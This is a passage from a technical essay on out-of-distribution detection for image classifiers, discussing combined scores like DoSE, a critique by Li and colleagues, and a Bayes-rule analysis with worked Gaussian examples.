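If the gap between normal inputs and outliers is known, the learner can accept every input within that distance of a training example. In the case closest to DoSE, the density of normal inputs changes gradually, so it must fall towards zero before the outliers begin, and few normal inputs lie near the border. The learner can then estimate the density and accept the regions where it is high enough.

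For a combined score, however, these assumptions must hold for the lists of statistics as well as the original inputs. Two collections with no image in common can still produce the same lists. Heavy overlap between the lists would explain DoSE's near-chance results on CIFAR-100 and mirrored CIFAR-10.

If there is a gap between the lists, it is easier to learn with fewer statistics. Suppose each statistic ranges over 6 standard deviations, and the learner needs a training example within 1 standard deviation of almost every normal input. Dividing the range into cells so small that any two points in a cell are that close takes 81 cells for two statistics, about 540,000 for five and more than 10²⁸ for 20. Many cells would contain hardly any normal data, so the learner needs fewer examples than this, but the number can still grow quickly. Extra statistics may separate more outliers from normal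 inputs but make the boundary harder to learn.

### Do combined scores address the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A classifier's features for an input can be unusual, and its outputs can show that the label is uncertain, but neither property is the same as being out-of-distribution.

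A ResNet-18 trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. Dogs produced almost the same features as cats, because its training had never required it to tell them apart, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Uncertainty scores can make the opposite mistake and flag in-distribution pictures as outliers. ImageNet pictures that contain several objects have uncertain labels, so these scores separated them from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

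Li and colleagues also tested a combined score, the sum of the normalised Mahalanobis distance and maximum softmax probability. It improved detection of textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on two other sets of outliers. This is a narrow test of combining, because both scores came from the same classifier. The softmax probabilities are calculated from the last layer's features, so they can't reflect a difference that those features lack. A denoiser or a separately trained encoder might detect it, and the three encoders that Bhuyan combined failed on different outliers.

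Larger networks reduce the problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet pictures from pictures of new classes by their features, to estimate how well any detector could do with those features. Even with their largest network, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score of 1. They call this shortfall irreducible, but that is too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate the features better.

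Their objection to density estimation applies to combined scores whatever statistics they use. Let π be the share of outliers among all inputs, p(t) the density of a list of statistics t on normal data, and q(t) its density on outliers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is out-of-distribution is

P(OOD | t) = π q(t) / ( π q(t) + (1 − π) p(t) ).

A density-based combined score estimates only p(t). In an example from Li and colleagues, normal inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The exact normal density has an AUROC of 0.855, because it treats unusually low values as suspicious too. A model that wrongly places the mean far below zero has an AUROC of 0.921, because it ranks higher values as more suspicious. A one-sided p-value computed from the correct density gives the same ranking as the wrong model.

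The best defence of combined scores is that nobody can calculate P(OOD | t) from normal data alone, because the formula requires q and π. Any detector designed without outliers must assume something about both. If q is constant over the range of the statistics, P(OOD | t) rises whenever p(t) falls, so ranking inputs by low density is the best possible ranking. Suppose a statistic is standard Gaussian on normal data, and 1% of inputs are outliers, spread evenly between −10 and 10. An input with a value of 0 has a 0.1% chance of being an outlier, compared with 10% at a value of 3 and 79% at a value of 4.

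This defence works only if the assumption about q is reasonable. If the outliers cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an input at 4 is almost certainly normal, and the density ranks inputs in exactly the wrong order. One-sided p-values depend on a different assumption, that outliers become more common relative to normal inputs as the value rises. Li and colleagues' objection is therefore a good reason for designers to state which outliers they expect, but not to abandon combined scores.

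If q(t) equals p(t) everywhere, the formula gives π for every input, so the statistics provide no evidence and no assumption can help. Zhang and colleagues proved that this blind spot must exist.

Li and colleagues consider an "anything else" class, trained on examples of outliers, the most natural remedy, but it depends on having the right examples. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the training outliers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

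Detection may not always be the right goal. For noisy images or scans from another hospital, a classifier that still works may be more useful than an alarm. A combined score can't show whether the classifier still works, because an input with an unusual combination of statistics may still be classified correctly. On BROAD, for instance, the ResNet-50 classified most of the BigGAN images correctly, so a detector that flagged them all would have withheld mostly correct answers.
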